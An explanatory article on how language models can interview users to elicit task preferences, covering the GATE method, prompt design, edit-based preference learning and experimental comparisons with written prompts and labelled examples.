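# Language models that interview users to learn a task or preference

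## Why people find it hard to tell a model what they want

People usually instruct a language model by writing down what they want, but they tend to leave out more than they notice. Some people therefore have a model interview them, asking what they want from a task and following up on their answers. The same model, or a different one, then uses the record of the interview to decide new cases as the person would have. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) named this technique generative active task elicitation, or GATE. A revised version (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) appeared under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

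In an example from Li and colleagues, a reader tells a news app that she likes tennis articles. She may follow the professional tour and want match reports, or she may play at weekends and want to improve her serve. Either kind of reader could type the same sentence, and a handful of tennis articles marked with a thumbs-up might not distinguish them. The articles also wouldn't show whether she enjoys satire about tennis.

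The app has to get the user's *task* right. Li and colleagues define a task as a function *f* that takes an input *x* (an article) and returns an output *y* (how much the user wants to read it). Each person has their own function, so recommending articles to Pat and recommending articles to Avery are different tasks, even though the app and the articles are the same. A *task specification*, *s*, is whatever the user supplies to define the task, such as a prompt, a set of rated articles or an interview transcript, and *elicitation* is the process of getting it from the user. The *interviewer* is the language model that asks the questions (the GATE papers call it the elicitation policy). The *predictor* is the model that reads *s* and predicts the user's decisions on articles not used in the elicitation.

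A task is ambiguous when its specification fits more than one task. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) tested this with sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. People saw one sentence labeled X and one labeled Y, then had to label a third. When the instruction named the feature that determined the label, they were perfect on all but one of the six tasks. When it did not, they scored about 50%, which is chance, because the examples did not show which feature counted. The exception was negation, which people got right every time even when the instruction did not name it, perhaps because a "not" stands out to everyone. An incomplete specification can still work, but only when people make the same guess about what is missing.

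### Features, trade-offs and edge cases

To specify a task, a person has to work out which features matter, weigh them against each other, and predict how they will combine in unexpected cases. Li and colleagues treat these as separate difficulties, and later work has found evidence on each.

People forget to mention relevant details when they write a prompt. In the drawing that opens the GATE paper, an invented user writes that they like science and dislike finance, but doesn't mention tennis. When an interviewer asks about hobbies, the same user says they play tennis and read a lot about it. Real logs contain plenty of similar omissions. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent (a model that searches for sources and writes a cited report), and kept those in which the researcher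 reworded a query after reading the answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. Of those 176, 45% added a limit such as a time period or population, 37% a technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer itself, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample excludes every conversation in which the first query was good enough, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

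Sometimes people can't say what they want because they haven't formed a view yet. A beginner who has never heard of a kick serve cannot say whether she wants articles about it. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that this is normal for non-experts. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All 25 asked for help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Any written preference counted, so some may have been formed on the spot.

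People may say what they care about without saying how to weigh it. Suppose the tennis reader says that she cares about technique and brevity. She still has not said whether she prefers a long article on the serve to a short one on last night's match. Even a single stated priority can be interpreted in different ways. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) had two research agents, one running on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, sometimes with a request to give special attention to growth or to resilience. Of the 24 reports with such a request, 21 took up the focus. But when the priority was growth, the OpenAI reports that ranked the companies weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the Anthropic ones went by the pace of growth and favoured Alphabet. No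 agent asked what the user meant in any of the 36 runs, though I would not make much of this because no user was available to reply.

Edge cases are hard because the user has to think of them in advance. One test article in the GATE drawing has the headline "Behind Serena's Killer Serve", which is about both the tour and the serve. Our reader could not have given a rule for it without first imagining such an article. Models fill some of these gaps unaided. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and tested how GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 behaved when the prompt omitted a requirement. In 41.1% of cases, the model still met the omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. For conditional requirements, such as a warning about the weather, the share was 22.9%.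 The strongest of the three models met unstated requirements most often, so current models probably do better. Listing every requirement did not solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list in the prompt grew.

People also overestimate how fully their prompts describe what they want. In Li and colleagues' experiment, participants who had written a prompt about their reading tastes rated its coverage at 5.3 on a seven-point scale, but lowered the rating to 3.9 after judging a set of real articles. For a prompt about the ethics of stealing bread, the rating fell less, from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

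The same thing happens to professionals. *Who Validates the Validators?* describes nine practitioners who graded a model's attempts to pick out well-known entities from tweets.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that participants changed their criteria as they graded outputs, which it calls criteria drift. Two participants first failed any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found a similar shift among domain experts and lay users, but leaves open whether they were refining real standards or reacting to the outputs they happened to see.

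*Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023) uses a broader term, the "gulf of envisioning", for the distance between an intention and a workable prompt. It includes not knowing how to phrase the request, what output to expect, or how to judge that output. Users may also not know what the model can do, a difficulty missing from Li and colleagues' list. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still counts the gulf among the core challenges for designers, although the study it cites on badly underspecified prompts is from 2023.

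### Four ways to get a specification

Li and colleagues classify the available methods in two ways. A method is passive if the user gives the whole specification at once, and interactive if later questions can depend on earlier answers. It is example-based if the user labels particular cases, and free-form if the user can give any information they can put into words.

| | Passive | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
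| **Example-based** | Labelled examples (supervised learning) | Pool-based active learning |
| **Free-form** | User-written prompt | GATE |

With labelled examples, the tennis reader marks a batch of articles yes or no and a model learns from the marks. In pool-based active learning, an algorithm repeatedly picks the article from a fixed collection whose label would be most informative and asks her about it. With a user-written prompt, she describes her tastes in a paragraph, which the model uses to make predictions. Under GATE, a language model writes its own questions one at a time, based on her earlier answers.

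Active learning can only ask about items in its pool, so if the pool has no articles on technique, it will never ask a reader about her serve. She can mention her serve in a prompt, but only if she thinks of it. GATE is meant to avoid both limits. It fits the free-form row somewhat loosely, because in one variant the model invents an article and asks whether she would read it, which is much like labelling. However, she can still answer at any length.

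Interviewing people about what they want is much older than language models. Software engineers do it in a stage called requirements elicitation, and Li and colleagues note that its methods serve clients who cannot fully anticipate or describe their own needs. In classical preference elicitation, an analyst asks someone to choose between bundles of attributes, such as a job with more pay and less leave or one with less pay and more leave, and fits a numerical utility function to the choices. This requires somebody to have already listed the attributes.

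### Cost against alignment

A specification should be cheap for the user to produce and should let the predictor decide as she would. Li and colleagues combine the two aims in one quantity and look for the elicitation method that makes it smallest:

$$\min_{\mathcal{E}}\; \mathbb{E}_{H_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{E}(H_f)}\left[\alpha\cdot C(s)+\beta\cdot A(f,\hat f(s))\right]$$

- $H_f$ is the tennis reader, and $f$ is her actual taste in articles.
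- $\mathcal{E}$ is the method that draws a specification out of her, such as an interviewer or an empty text box.
- $s\sim\mathcal{E}(H_f)$ is the specification that results, for instance the transcript. It counts as random because the same interview could go differently on another day.
- $\hat f(s)$ is the predictor's version of her taste after reading $s$.
- $C(s)$ is what $s$ cost her, perhaps the number of words she typed.
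- $A(f,\hat f(s))$ is the distance between her decisions and the predictor's. One choice is the average gap over articles, $\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f(x)-\hat f(x)\rVert$.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much a unit of effort matters against a unit of error.

The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs denote averages, one over possible specifications and one over the population of users. A method that works only for certain specifications or certain users will therefore score badly.

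In an invented example, a reader wants one article, a serving lesson ($f(x) = 1$), and does not want another, a match report ($f(x) = 0$). She types four words, "I like tennis articles". The predictor gives the lesson a probability of 0.9 and the match report 0.8, so the gaps are 0.1 and 0.8, and their average, $A$, is 0.45. An interviewer then asks what she reads tennis articles for, and she adds six words, "my own serve, not the tour". The probability for the match report falls to 0.1, and $A$ falls to 0.1. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.005$ per word, the total falls from 0.47 to 0.15. The question would lower the total for any $\alpha$ below about 0.058, which is over ten times the value used here. With yes-or-no decisions like these, the gap on each article is one minus *p(correct)*, the probability that the predictor gives to the user's actual answer.

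In their own experiment, Li and colleagues held each person's effort roughly fixed, at up to five minutes, and compared how well the predictors matched. They did not minimise the formula or put values on $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The formula also assumes that the reader's taste, $f$, is complete before anyone asks about it. Criteria drift makes that doubtful. Saracay and colleagues still assume a fixed target item that the user would want, but they let the user become aware of her preferences only gradually during the conversation. On their account, a method can fail by asking a good question too early.

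### People have to differ

An interview can improve predictions only if people want different things. Otherwise the predictor could rely on what it learned in training. Without being told to, models met 70.7% of the formatting requirements that Yang and colleagues tested, such as starting with a summary, probably because most users want similar formatting. Asking the tennis reader whether she wants a summary would probably waste a question.

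To check that their own test cases were not of this kind, Li and colleagues computed the entropy of participants' answers to each yes-or-no question. If a share $p$ of participants said yes, the entropy is $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits. It measures how uncertain one person's answer is when only the group's split is known, and it ranges from 0 if everybody agrees to 1 if the group splits evenly. The average over the questions was 0.77 bits, which is the entropy of a single question that about 77 people in 100 answered one way and 23 the other.

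Few questions may have had entropy close to the average of 0.77 bits, since many had high entropy and many had little. Still, the average limits how well a predictor could do without asking users anything. If it gave every participant the majority's answer to each question, it would be wrong on roughly 22% to 39% of the judgements, depending on how the disagreement was spread over the questions. An interview could probably remove only part of that error, because some of the entropy must be noise. For example, a reader who would take an article on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday adds to the entropy, but questions about her tastes can't predict her answer on a given day.

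## Building the interviewer step by step

A GATE interviewer needs no additional training. Li and colleagues built theirs from GPT-4, using one prompt for asking questions, another for making predictions, and a short loop to connect them.

### The loop

1. Describe the domain in a sentence or two. For news articles, the aim is to learn which topics the user likes to read about.
2. Start an empty transcript.
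3. Give the interviewer the description and the transcript so far. Ask for the one question whose answer would reveal most about what the user wants.
4. Show the user the question and wait for an answer.
5. Add the question and the answer to the transcript.
6. If time remains, return to step 3.
7. Give the predictor the finished transcript and one new case. Ask for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the user would say yes. Do the same for each of the other cases.

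The same procedure in symbols is:

$$q_t=I(d,s_{t-1}),\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}\cup\{(q_t,a_t)\},\qquad \hat f(x)=P(s_T,x)\in[0,1]$$

Here $d$ is the domain description, $q_t$ is the $t$-th question, $a_t$ is the user's answer to it, and $s_t$ is the transcript at that point. $I$ is the interviewer, $P$ is the predictor, $T$ is the number of questions that fit in the available time, and $x$ is a new case. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the tennis reader's first answer can affect the fifth question only because the transcript contains it. The predictor's only information about her is $s_T$.

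In step 3, the interviewer writes a question in response to the request for the most informative one, without any calculation of how informative it is. Other methods compute the choice of question or train a model to make it.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the questions stopped after five minutes, not counting the time GPT-4 took to respond, but participants could finish their last answer. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to 0, so two people who gave identical answers would have seen much the same questions.

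### The prompt for asking

The asking prompt contains the domain description, the transcript, and a request for the next question. Li and colleagues do not report testing the prompt with each instruction removed in turn, so the instructions' purposes, as described below, are partly inferred.

For articles, the description advises going for "breadth rather than depth". The held-out cases in that domain were 16 articles from popular newspapers and magazines, so ten good questions about tennis might help with only one of them. Li and colleagues left this advice out of their other two domains, the ethics of stealing a loaf of bread and the format of email addresses, where all the test cases concern a single subject. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) instead describes a questioner that starts with broad concepts and gets more detailed as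 the conversation goes on.

The article description also includes an instruction not to assume that any answer is complete. If the interviewer treated "I like science" as a complete answer, it would spend the remaining time asking about kinds of science and never learn about the tennis.

In all three domains, the transcript is followed by an instruction to cover an aspect that earlier questions have not. Without it, the interviewer could easily ask the same question in new words, since it works from the same description every time.

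The prompt also calls for a "bite-sized" question, which takes less effort to answer and makes a full answer more likely. GPT-4 did not follow this strictly. It asked one participant which online forums they used and what drew them there. In another question, it asked about both subdomains and special characters, though the participant answered both parts, saying that subdomains and underscores were fine but plus signs were not.

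The ban on unexplained jargon matters most for email addresses, where the part before the @ sign is technically called the "local part". In a transcript that Li and colleagues print, the interviewer uses "username part" instead, which more people would understand. The prompt specifies the question "and nothing else" because whatever the model writes appears directly on the user's screen.

The prompt for edge cases drops the instruction about size and jargon but adds a sample case and a fixed format. Each invented article must have a website name, a title and a description, the same format in which participants later saw the real test articles. The user therefore makes the same kind of judgement that the predictor will have to make.

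### The prompt for predicting

The predictor receives the transcript, a sentence explaining that the transcript reflects one user's preferences, and a single new case. It must return only a number. Li and colleagues also tell it to make its best guess if it is uncertain, presumably to prevent refusals and caveats.

Li and colleagues asked for a probability because yes-or-no predictions had failed in pilot runs. The model tended to give the same answer for the whole test set, perhaps because its threshold for "yes" was in the wrong place. For example, if the model assigned 0.4 to the serving lesson and 0.1 to the match report, a yes-or-no format would turn both into "no" and lose the correct ranking. At the time, OpenAI's interface did not give access to GPT-4's token probabilities, so they had the model write the number as text.

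### Four forms of question

Li and colleagues first tried letting people chat freely with the model. The model repeated itself, became incoherent, or followed the user's latest remark and lost track of the task. Restricting each interview to one type of question reduced these problems. They mention these trials only in a footnote and give no numbers.

The restriction probably works because every call starts with the task description again and puts the request for a new question after the transcript, so the user's latest remark is never the last thing in the prompt. Current models presumably drift less than GPT-4 did in 2023, but builders still take precautions. *SparkMe* (Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang, 2026) presents an interviewer for social research that converses more freely, while a separate model tracks which topics the interviewer has covered.

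The restriction keeps users from getting help with a question they don't understand. Li and colleagues told participants that the chatbot could not respond to follow-up questions, whereas the shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study could ask for an example or an explanation.

**Generated edge cases.** The interviewer makes up a concrete example for the user to accept or reject. One participant saw an invented article about yoga and mental health and answered "No". The answer rules out that article but doesn't show whether the participant dislikes yoga, health writing in general, or anything described as a "deep dive". Users can also give a reason. When the interviewer asked about taking a loaf from a large corporation to feed one's family, a participant replied that feeding the family was probably fine but that stealing to get back at the corporation was not. The interviewer hadn't asked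 about revenge, and the predictor can use that part of the answer in other scenarios.

**Yes-or-no questions** usually ask about a whole category, so one answer can apply to many cases. For example, "Do you enjoy articles about politics?" covers thousands of articles, so it clearly differs from a question about an edge case. The difference nearly disappears in the stolen-loaf example. The interviewer asked whether stealing was ethical if the thief could afford the bread but the store was closed, which already describes a particular situation. The participant said no, because the thief would damage the store.

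A bare "yes" or "no" can supply at most one bit, and people often wanted to say more. One participant said that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked to read political articles. Li and colleagues gave everyone a text box, even for yes-or-no questions, and replacing it with buttons would lose such answers. A scale is a compromise between buttons and free text. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) includes a prompt for an interviewer that offers levels, such as 1 to 5 for the amount of detail. A five-point answer can supply up to $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits.

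**Open-ended questions** let users answer in their own words and mention things the interviewer did not ask about. One participant said they used Reddit to fine-tune what they saw and wouldn't like a feed that was too generic. No list of topics would have captured this preference. It is also hard to apply, because a predictor has to decide whether an article on, say, fusion cooking counts as generic. Open answers can also leave gaps. When the interviewer asked which special characters an email address should allow, and where, a participant wrote, "A dot separating name". The predictor has to guess whether hyphens are forbidden or the participant just did not think of them.

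The system can also show the user **candidate outputs** and ask them to choose or correct one. Li and colleagues did not test this form, but it suits writing tasks, where people often recognise a good draft more easily than they can describe one. In *PersonaMail* (2026), a study of an email-writing tool, participants could compare versions of a passage in different styles. Several said this helped when a passage felt awkward and they did not know how to fix it. One said that editing it alone would have meant first working out what their intent "really is".

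Choices can also reveal what people would get wrong in describing their preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to make 750 choices between pairs of situations in which an AI might help them draft something. Participants ranked urgency as the most important factor, but it had no bearing on their choices, which depended mostly on how much effort the writing would take. Designing a system around the choices instead of the stated reasons brought only a small gain, predicting 61.3% of choices rather than 57.7%. A choice between two options also doesn't show whether the user likes either of them.

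### Learning from edits

An edit shows exactly which words the user wanted to change, and the user makes it anyway in the course of the work. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a system called CIPHER that turns edits into written preferences. Each time the user needs a new summary or email, it works as follows:

1. Find the past documents most similar to the new one, and look up the preference that the system noted for each.
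2. Have a language model merge those notes into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
3. Write a draft that follows the description.
4. Let the user edit the draft, and count the tokens (words or parts of words) that they inserted, deleted or replaced.
5. If the count is very low, store the current description as correct. If not, have the model describe the preference that best explains the edits, and store that.

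Because the system looks up similar documents, it can learn that someone wants a chatty email to a friend and a formal one to a manager. Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 documents in each of two writing tasks, and its drafts needed less editing than those from the methods they compared it with. But GPT-4 played the user in these tests, with a list of preferences to enforce.

Real people edit differently from simulated users. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had 30 people revise ten summaries each, for an audience of either children or busy managers. They tried two simplified methods, one that put the user's last five edits into the prompt as examples and one that kept a running list of written preferences, somewhat as CIPHER does. After just one round with a simulated user, both methods beat a baseline that ignored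 the edits. With people, only the running list led to less editing over time. Just eight participants used it, and all of them seem to have simply cut sentences, so Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call the list better.

They also looked at the preferences the model had written down. In one case, it correctly noted that the user had shortened the summary "significantly", but later summaries did not get shorter, because the note did not record the length of the original or the revision. The model also rarely speculated in its notes about which parts the user had removed and why. A builder could store word counts with each edit, but the reason for an edit is harder to recover without asking the user.

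A user who leaves a sentence unedited does not necessarily approve of it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) simulates a "weak" user who fixes only some of the mismatches with their preferences in any one draft. Gröner and Chiou also report other researchers' criticism of Gao and colleagues' setup, which is that a finished draft primes people to settle for something acceptable with as little work as possible. In both situations, CIPHER could store the wrong description as correct because the edit count is low.

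### A worked interview

The following interview with the tennis reader is invented. It mixes types of questions, whereas Li and colleagues used only one type in each interview.

The transcript is empty, so the interviewer starts broadly by asking the user what she likes to read about in her free time. She types, "Tennis, mostly. I play on Saturdays and my serve is terrible."

The interviewer follows the instruction on breadth and asks what she reads about apart from sport, whereas a friend would probably ask about the serve. She answers, "Recipes. No politics, I get enough of that at work."

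The first two questions were about topics, so the third is about the articles themselves. The interviewer asks what makes her give up on one halfway, and she answers, "Length. Anything over ten minutes I save and never open."

For the fourth question, the interviewer invents an article, a report on last night's tennis titled "Top Seed Out in Second Round", and asks whether she would read it. She answers, "No, I'd just look up the score." The fifth question asks about another invented article, a short satire about players who grunt, and she answers, "Ha, yes, if it's short."

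The interview ends when time runs out. The transcript consists of these five questions and answers, in order and word for word. The predictor receives it with a new article, "Why Your Second Serve Lands in the Net", a four-minute lesson for club players, and returns 0.95. All the relevant answers favor the article, since she plays, she is unhappy with her serve and the article is short.

In a separate call, the predictor receives the same transcript with "Behind Serena's Killer Serve", the headline from the GATE drawing. Suppose the article is a twenty-minute profile. The predictor returns 0.35 because the article is about serving but is also long and about a professional, and the reader has never explained how she weighs topic, length, and level of play.

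If she would in fact read both articles, *p(correct)* is 0.95 for the lesson and 0.35 for the profile, an average of 0.65. If the predictor had given each article 0.3 before the interview, the five questions raised the average by 0.35. Asking about one more edge case, a long article about serving, might have settled the profile with a one-word answer. The question about other subjects didn't improve the prediction for either article, but it would have helped if the test set had included a recipe or an election report. Broad questions help only if the new cases are as varied as the questions.

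### Choices left to the builder

**The interviewer's inputs.** Li and colleagues give their interviewer only the domain description and the transcript, plus one sample case when it writes edge cases. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) present CLIPR, a system for household assistants whose interviewer also gets a small set of typical requests, without the right answers. CLIPR looks for features on which the available options differ, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks about those the user has not yet covered. This gives the interviewer a concrete basis for choosing questions, provided that the sample requests resemble the user's later ones.

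The interviewer and the predictor can be the same model or different ones. Li and colleagues used GPT-4 for both roles in their main experiment. Mixtral, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4 in either role on the article task. They also gave the GPT-4 transcripts to GPT-4o, a newer model, for prediction. The results were similar for articles and the loaf but weaker for email addresses. One participant had said that an address need not contain a period after the @ sign, and then accepted user@domain.edu. GPT-4 predicted this correctly, but GPT-4o predicted that they would reject it, apparently because it gave the earlier "no" too much weight. Because changing the predictor can alter the results even on the same transcripts, it helps to keep old transcripts and rerun the predictions whenever the model changes.

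SparkMe divides the work further, with one model that asks questions, one that takes notes and tracks coverage, and one that plans ahead. In simulated interviews, it covered more of a fixed list of topics than any of the four systems that Anugraha and colleagues compared it with, scoring 0.977 out of 1. Using more models does not guarantee better coverage, though. StorySage, which also uses several, scored 0.643, while a single model that worked through the list in order scored 0.894.

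**Raw transcript or summary.** GATE gives the predictor the raw transcript. CLIPR has a model turn the transcript into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold", and gives the predictor only the rules. When Hyk and Saisubramanian compared the two with simulated users, CLIPR was more accurate on three household benchmarks. On the one about kitchen requests, its accuracy was 83.3% and GATE's was 64.0%. The comparison favours CLIPR, though, because only CLIPR could question the user again and revise its rules when its accuracy dropped.

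In a study with 30 people and up to five opening questions, CLIPR scored 84.0% and GATE 69.5% on familiar kinds of request. On unfamiliar ones, they scored 87.3% and 85.3%, a difference too small to show which was better. With a simulated user and 15 questions, accuracy on familiar requests was 100% with GATE's raw transcript and 94.6% with the rules. A long transcript may contain enough detail to make up for being untidy.

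Users can also check rules, and 96.7% of the participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. Rules written by one model often worked with another. But a summary can change what the user said. In an excerpt from the study, a participant asks for no caffeine after 2 pm, and the rule reads "after lunch", which would wrongly exclude coffee between noon and 2 pm for someone who eats at noon. The Cold-Start prompt partly guards against this by having the model record what the user said as evidence for each preference in the profile and leave out anything they have no strong view on. It is probably safest to give the predictor the summary and keep the transcript, so that someone can trace a bad decision back to the original answer.

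Li and colleagues ask the model for one prediction per call, while Hyk and Saisubramanian put ten requests in each call to save money and ask for a choice, a brief reason and a confidence score for each. Batching lets the model's answer on one case influence the next, which separate calls prevent.

An interview can end after a set time or a set number of turns. Slow typists answer fewer questions under a time limit, while a turn limit gives everyone the same number of questions but lets some interviews run much longer. Li and colleagues used five minutes with people and five turns with simulated users, who have no typing speed. Hyk and Saisubramanian found that GATE did worse with five turns than with 15, also with simulated users.

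The interviewer can also decide when to stop. CLIPR's interviewer ends its message with a marker when it judges that it has learned enough, and a turn limit ends the interview if the marker never appears. This relies on the model's judgement of what it has left to learn. SparkMe's interviewer stops when its list has no open topics left, which is easier to check but requires somebody to write the list first.

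## Interview, written prompt or labelled examples: tests with real people

A five-minute interview is worth a user's time only if she could not have spent that time better. The tennis reader could instead have written a paragraph about her tastes or marked a series of articles yes or no. Li and colleagues ran the main experiment comparing these options, with 388 people. Later studies have tested parts of the comparison with other tasks and newer models.

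### The GATE experiment

Each participant used one method in one domain, so the experiment compares groups of people, not the same person under several methods. Li and colleagues recruited English speakers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and for the email task they added people from computer-science programmes at several US universities. They registered the design and the planned analysis in advance. The groups were small:

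| Method | Articles | Stolen loaf | Email addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Labelling random articles | 30 | – | – |
| Pool-based active learning | 31 | – | – |
| Interview, generated edge cases | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Interview, yes-or-no questions | 31 | 30 | 19 |
| Interview, open-ended questions | 31 | 31 | 19 |

Participants had up to five minutes to produce a specification, then answered yes or no to every held-out case in their domain. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 conducted the interviews and made the predictions for every method, including written prompts and labelled examples.

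Li and colleagues tested the article domain on 16 held-out articles. For the domain about stealing a loaf of bread, they wrote 28 short scenarios that drew on a range of moral theories, from utilitarianism to animal welfare. In one, somebody takes back bread from the person who stole it from them. The 54 email addresses followed an internet standard for address formats and varied in special characters, length, alphabet and subdomains. Participants had to say whether each string looked like a reasonable address, not whether it would work. They made 10,852 judgements across the three domains, but the comparison between methods depends on the number of people in each group, because one person's answers tend to be correlated.

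Li and colleagues tested labelling only in the article domain, because they had no ready collection of bread scenarios or odd email addresses. One group labelled random articles from the Microsoft News Dataset, which contains about 160,000. For the other group, a program sorted articles into 15 clusters by meaning and asked about one article from each cluster in turn. GPT-4 used the labels from both groups as the specification.

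The clustering method is a limited form of pool-based active learning. It spreads the questions over many subjects but does not use the reader's answers to choose the next article, so it could show her another finance story right after she said "no" to one. Uncertainty sampling does use the answers, by picking the article the model is least sure about. Li and colleagues compared clustering, uncertainty sampling and random choice on simulated users, found no significant difference, and kept clustering. They had to use an older GPT-3 model's probabilities for uncertainty sampling because GPT-4's were unavailable. A better version of active learning might have been a stronger baseline for the interviews.

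### From p(correct) to an area

Across each participant's cases, Li and colleagues averaged *p(correct)*, the probability that the predictor gave to the participant's actual answer. They then calculated the gain by subtracting the average that GPT-4 reached with no information about the person. A gain of zero means the specification didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictions worse.

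Li and colleagues wanted to reward methods that help early, so they calculated the gain after each minute, using whatever the participant had supplied by then, and took the area under the resulting curve. Suppose that method A gains 0.04, 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 after minutes one to five, and method B gains 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.10. If straight lines join the points, starting from zero, each minute adds the average of the gains at its two ends:

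$$\text{area}=\sum_{t=1}^{5}\frac{g_{t-1}+g_t}{2},\qquad g_0=0$$

$$A:\;0.02+0.06+0.09+0.10+0.10=0.37$$

$$B:\;0.00+0.01+0.03+0.06+0.09=0.19$$

Both methods finish at 0.10, but A's area is almost twice B's. A user who stopped after two minutes would have a gain of 0.08 with A and 0.02 with B, while one who stayed for the full five minutes would have no reason to prefer A. The area is therefore a good measure for an app whose users tend to leave early, but a worse one for, say, a lawyer who is willing to spend the full time setting up a document filter.

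The clock stopped while GPT-4 composed its questions, although a real user would have had to wait. As a result, some curves ended before five minutes, and Li and colleagues explain in the 2023 version of the paper that they extended the last value to the five-minute mark.

The *p(correct)* score rewards overconfidence. Suppose a predictor has good reason to think there is a 70% chance that the reader wants an article. If it reports 0.7, its expected score is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$. If it reports 1.0, its expected score is 0.70. An overconfident predictor does better than a well-calibrated one as long as it favours the more likely answer. Some of the gain from an interview could therefore come from GPT-4 becoming more confident as it reads more text, even where it has learned little about the person.

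AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a useful check on this. It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher number to an article the reader would open than to one she would not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every wanted article ranks above every unwanted one. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so making them more extreme without changing their order does not raise it.

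The two measures can easily disagree. Suppose a participant would read 12 of the 16 articles. An interview reveals only that she reads nearly anything, so GPT-4 raises its predicted probability that she would read each article from 0.5 to 0.75. Her average *p(correct)* rises from 0.5 to 0.625, because $(12\times0.75+4\times0.25)/16=0.625$. Her AUROC stays at 0.5, because the predictions don't separate the four articles she would skip from the rest. A recommender that has to pick the best few articles needs the ordering, which AUROC measures.

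### Results by domain

Li and colleagues show the size of each gain only in a bar chart, with 95% confidence intervals. In the text, they report which differences were statistically significant at the 0.05 level.

The results were clearest for articles. All three kinds of interview improved significantly on the guesses GPT-4 made without any information about the user. Open-ended questions and at least one other kind of interview also beat written prompts, random labelling and pool-based active learning.

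For **email addresses**, open-ended questions also did significantly better than written prompts, but only the generated edge cases did significantly better than asking the user nothing. Written prompts scored slightly below asking nothing, so the result shows the weakness of the prompts at least as much as the strength of the interviews.

In the **stolen loaf** test, every kind of interview was significantly better than no information, but none was significantly better than a written prompt. This could mean that the methods are equally good, or that the groups were too small to tell them apart. With 30 people in each of two groups, a test at the 0.05 level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large. Sample size may not be the only problem, because Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, found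 no reliable gain on value-laden dilemmas even after an hour's interview and with GPT-5 as the predictor.

The other two measures weaken the case for interviews. On final *p(correct)*, which ignores speed, the interviews generally still came out ahead, but not always significantly. Li and colleagues infer that interviews reach a good level quickly and then stall, so further questions may not be worth asking. In the 2023 version, Li and colleagues counted an improvement over written prompts in 7 of 10 settings by area and in 6 of 10 by the absolute gain. (Three kinds of question in three domains make only nine, so the count seems to include something else.)

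The methods ranked in broadly the same order on AUROC, but the gains were smaller, especially for open-ended questions, and the results varied more from person to person. Li and colleagues plausibly attribute this to GPT-4's poor calibration, meaning that a score of 0.6 may not express the same confidence in one case as in another. The example of the reader who likes nearly everything suggests another explanation, that open answers taught GPT-4 more about how readily a person says yes than about which cases the person would reject. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

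Li and colleagues reran the article task with Mixtral, testing each of three sources of specification (questions from Mixtral, questions from GPT-4 and user-written prompts) with each of two predictors (Mixtral and GPT-4). Mixtral tended to focus on the first subject a user raised, but it came close to GPT-4 both as interviewer and as predictor, so the article result is less likely to be specific to one model. They did not rerun the email or bread tasks.

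### How a written prompt can do worse than nothing

A user who writes the rule ".com or .co.uk only" and then accepts user@domain.edu can make GPT-4's predictions worse than they would be with no specification. With invented numbers for illustration, GPT-4 might give the address a 0.95 chance of acceptance without the rule, because universities use .edu, and 0.05 with it. The rule then lowers *p(correct)* on that case by 0.90. Over 54 cases, one such mistake lowers the average by about 0.017, and ten would lower it by 0.17.

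The instructions may have made this worse. Li and colleagues asked prompt writers in the email task to imagine writing a regex, a formal pattern that a program uses to accept or reject text, and to think about which characters to permit and where, which encourages strict rules. They then asked participants a looser question, whether each string looked like a reasonable address. A participant could answer both honestly and still contradict themselves. Li and colleagues also note that the drop below the baseline was slight and could be noise.

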